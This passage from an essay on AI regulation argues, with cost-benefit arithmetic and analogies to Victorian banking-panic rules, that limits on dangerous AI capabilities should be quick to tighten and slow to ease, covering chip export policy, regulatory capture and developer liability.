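The Commerce Department loosened its limits on chip exports faster than it had tightened them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide framework for chip exports, which the Trump administration abandoned in May, days before companies had to comply. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent, and in January 2026 the department began considering licences for it case by case. By December 2026 Amodei was asking Congress for three more bills on chips, according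 to Mowshowitz.

This is one policy under two administrations with different aims, so the difference in speed may not be typical. But loosening was also simpler, because officials only had to approve sales, while tightening required them to work out which technical measure Nvidia would design around next.

### Which mistake costs more

A regulator who is unsure whether a model is dangerous can make two mistakes. Keeping a strict limit on a harmless model forgoes its benefits, and easing the limit for a dangerous one lets the harm happen. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, keeping the limit costs less on average when:

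p > benefits lost ÷ (benefits lost + harm done)

If the harm from a dangerous model would equal the benefits lost by restricting a safe one, the regulator should ease the limit unless the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the harm would be nine times as large, a 10 per cent chance of danger justifies keeping the limit. If it would be 99 times as large, a 1 per cent chance does.

Timing also matters, because a regulator can correct some mistakes later. Suppose each month of delay does 1 unit of harm, releasing a dangerous model does 100, and three more months of testing would catch four in five dangerous models. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, the delay does 3 units of harm and testing prevents an average of 4, so testing is worth doing. If the chance is 2 per cent, testing prevents an average of only 1.6, and the regulator should allow the release.

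In a Victorian banking panic, officials could not undo the harm caused by being too strict. A solvent bank that failed because it could not get notes might never reopen, whereas the Bank of England could withdraw excess notes within weeks. With a dangerous AI model, being too lenient is usually the mistake that cannot be undone. A developer can release a harmless model three months late, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

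| | Limit on notes in a banking panic | Limit on dangerous AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake that is harder to undo | Keeping the limit too long | Easing it too soon |
| Best trigger | Early signs of panic justify easing | Early signs of danger justify tightening; easing needs strong evidence of safety |
| Who may act alone | A minister who wants to ease | An official who wants to tighten |
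| Who must agree afterwards | Parliament | The legislature or an independent panel |

An AI rule modelled on the Bank Charter letters would let an official suspend a limit overnight. That official would face the same pressure as Gladstone, the Chancellor in 1866, who gave way on a day when bankers crowded in to see him. It would be safer to let officials tighten a limit overnight but require a slower procedure to ease it. Before 1914, Sweden could change its gold laws only if parliament voted for the same change twice, with an election in between. That would be far too slow for every revision of an AI threshold, but a legislature could require a second vote, or a second agency's consent, before anyone weakened a limit.

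Amodei's position on federal law has the same asymmetry. He wants any national AI law to set minimum requirements and, in most areas, to let each state impose stricter ones on developers that operate there. No state could relax the national requirements.

There are good objections to making limits hard to loosen. Strict limits can also do permanent harm, for instance if patients die while a useful drug is delayed, or if a less careful foreign developer takes the lead. Nobody can measure the harm from a model that does not yet exist, so an official who assumes a large enough disaster can justify almost any limit. And if every scare adds a restriction that is difficult to remove, the restrictions will pile up.

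An expiry date would help with the last problem. An emergency restriction could lapse after, say, 90 days unless the legislature or a panel confirmed it, provided testers could reach a result in that time. In 1857 ministers asked Parliament to extend their emergency permission only until 28 days after Parliament met again. A legislature could also allow narrow exceptions, such as letting security teams use a restricted model to repair software that criminals were already attacking. In 1866 the rule on profits deterred the people who needed the exception, and a legislature should avoid conditions that would do the same.

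### Capture and politics

Developers have good reason to try to influence a regulator with wide powers. They know more about their models than officials do, employ most of the people who understand them, and gain directly from a looser limit, while the benefits of a stricter one are spread across the public. The Bank of England's profits in 1866 show the risk of relying on a private company to carry out an emergency policy. Huang and Thomas found no evidence that the Bank passed on its profits from any of the three crises, although ministers had required it to.

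Politicians can misuse the same powers. The US government sought revenue from chip sales, which gave it a financial reason to relax a limit it had justified on security grounds. A government could also abuse a power to tighten limits, by threatening a developer it disliked with a sudden restriction or sparing one that supported it. Publishing reasons, applying limits to every developer at once, and allowing court review would make such abuse harder, though each would also slow an emergency decision.

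Bordo and Kydland's account suggests judging any change to an AI limit by whether people believe that new information explains it. When a government adjusts a technical detail of a rule, people who believe this keep trusting the rule, but those who suspect that the government's aims have changed expect further changes. The Commission could make an adjustment more credible by announcing in advance what evidence would lead it to move the threshold, and in which direction.

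A fixed rule doesn't remove the need for judgement. Walter Bagehot complained in *Lombard Street* that after the 1844 Act made the currency automatic, many people concluded that the Bank of England no longer had any public responsibility. Developers might likewise conclude that they have no responsibility for models below an AI limit. Amodei argues that complying with AI laws should not protect a company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness. That liability would give developers a reason to act on a danger the rule had missed, even if the regulator, like the Federal Reserve in 1931, could have acted but did not.
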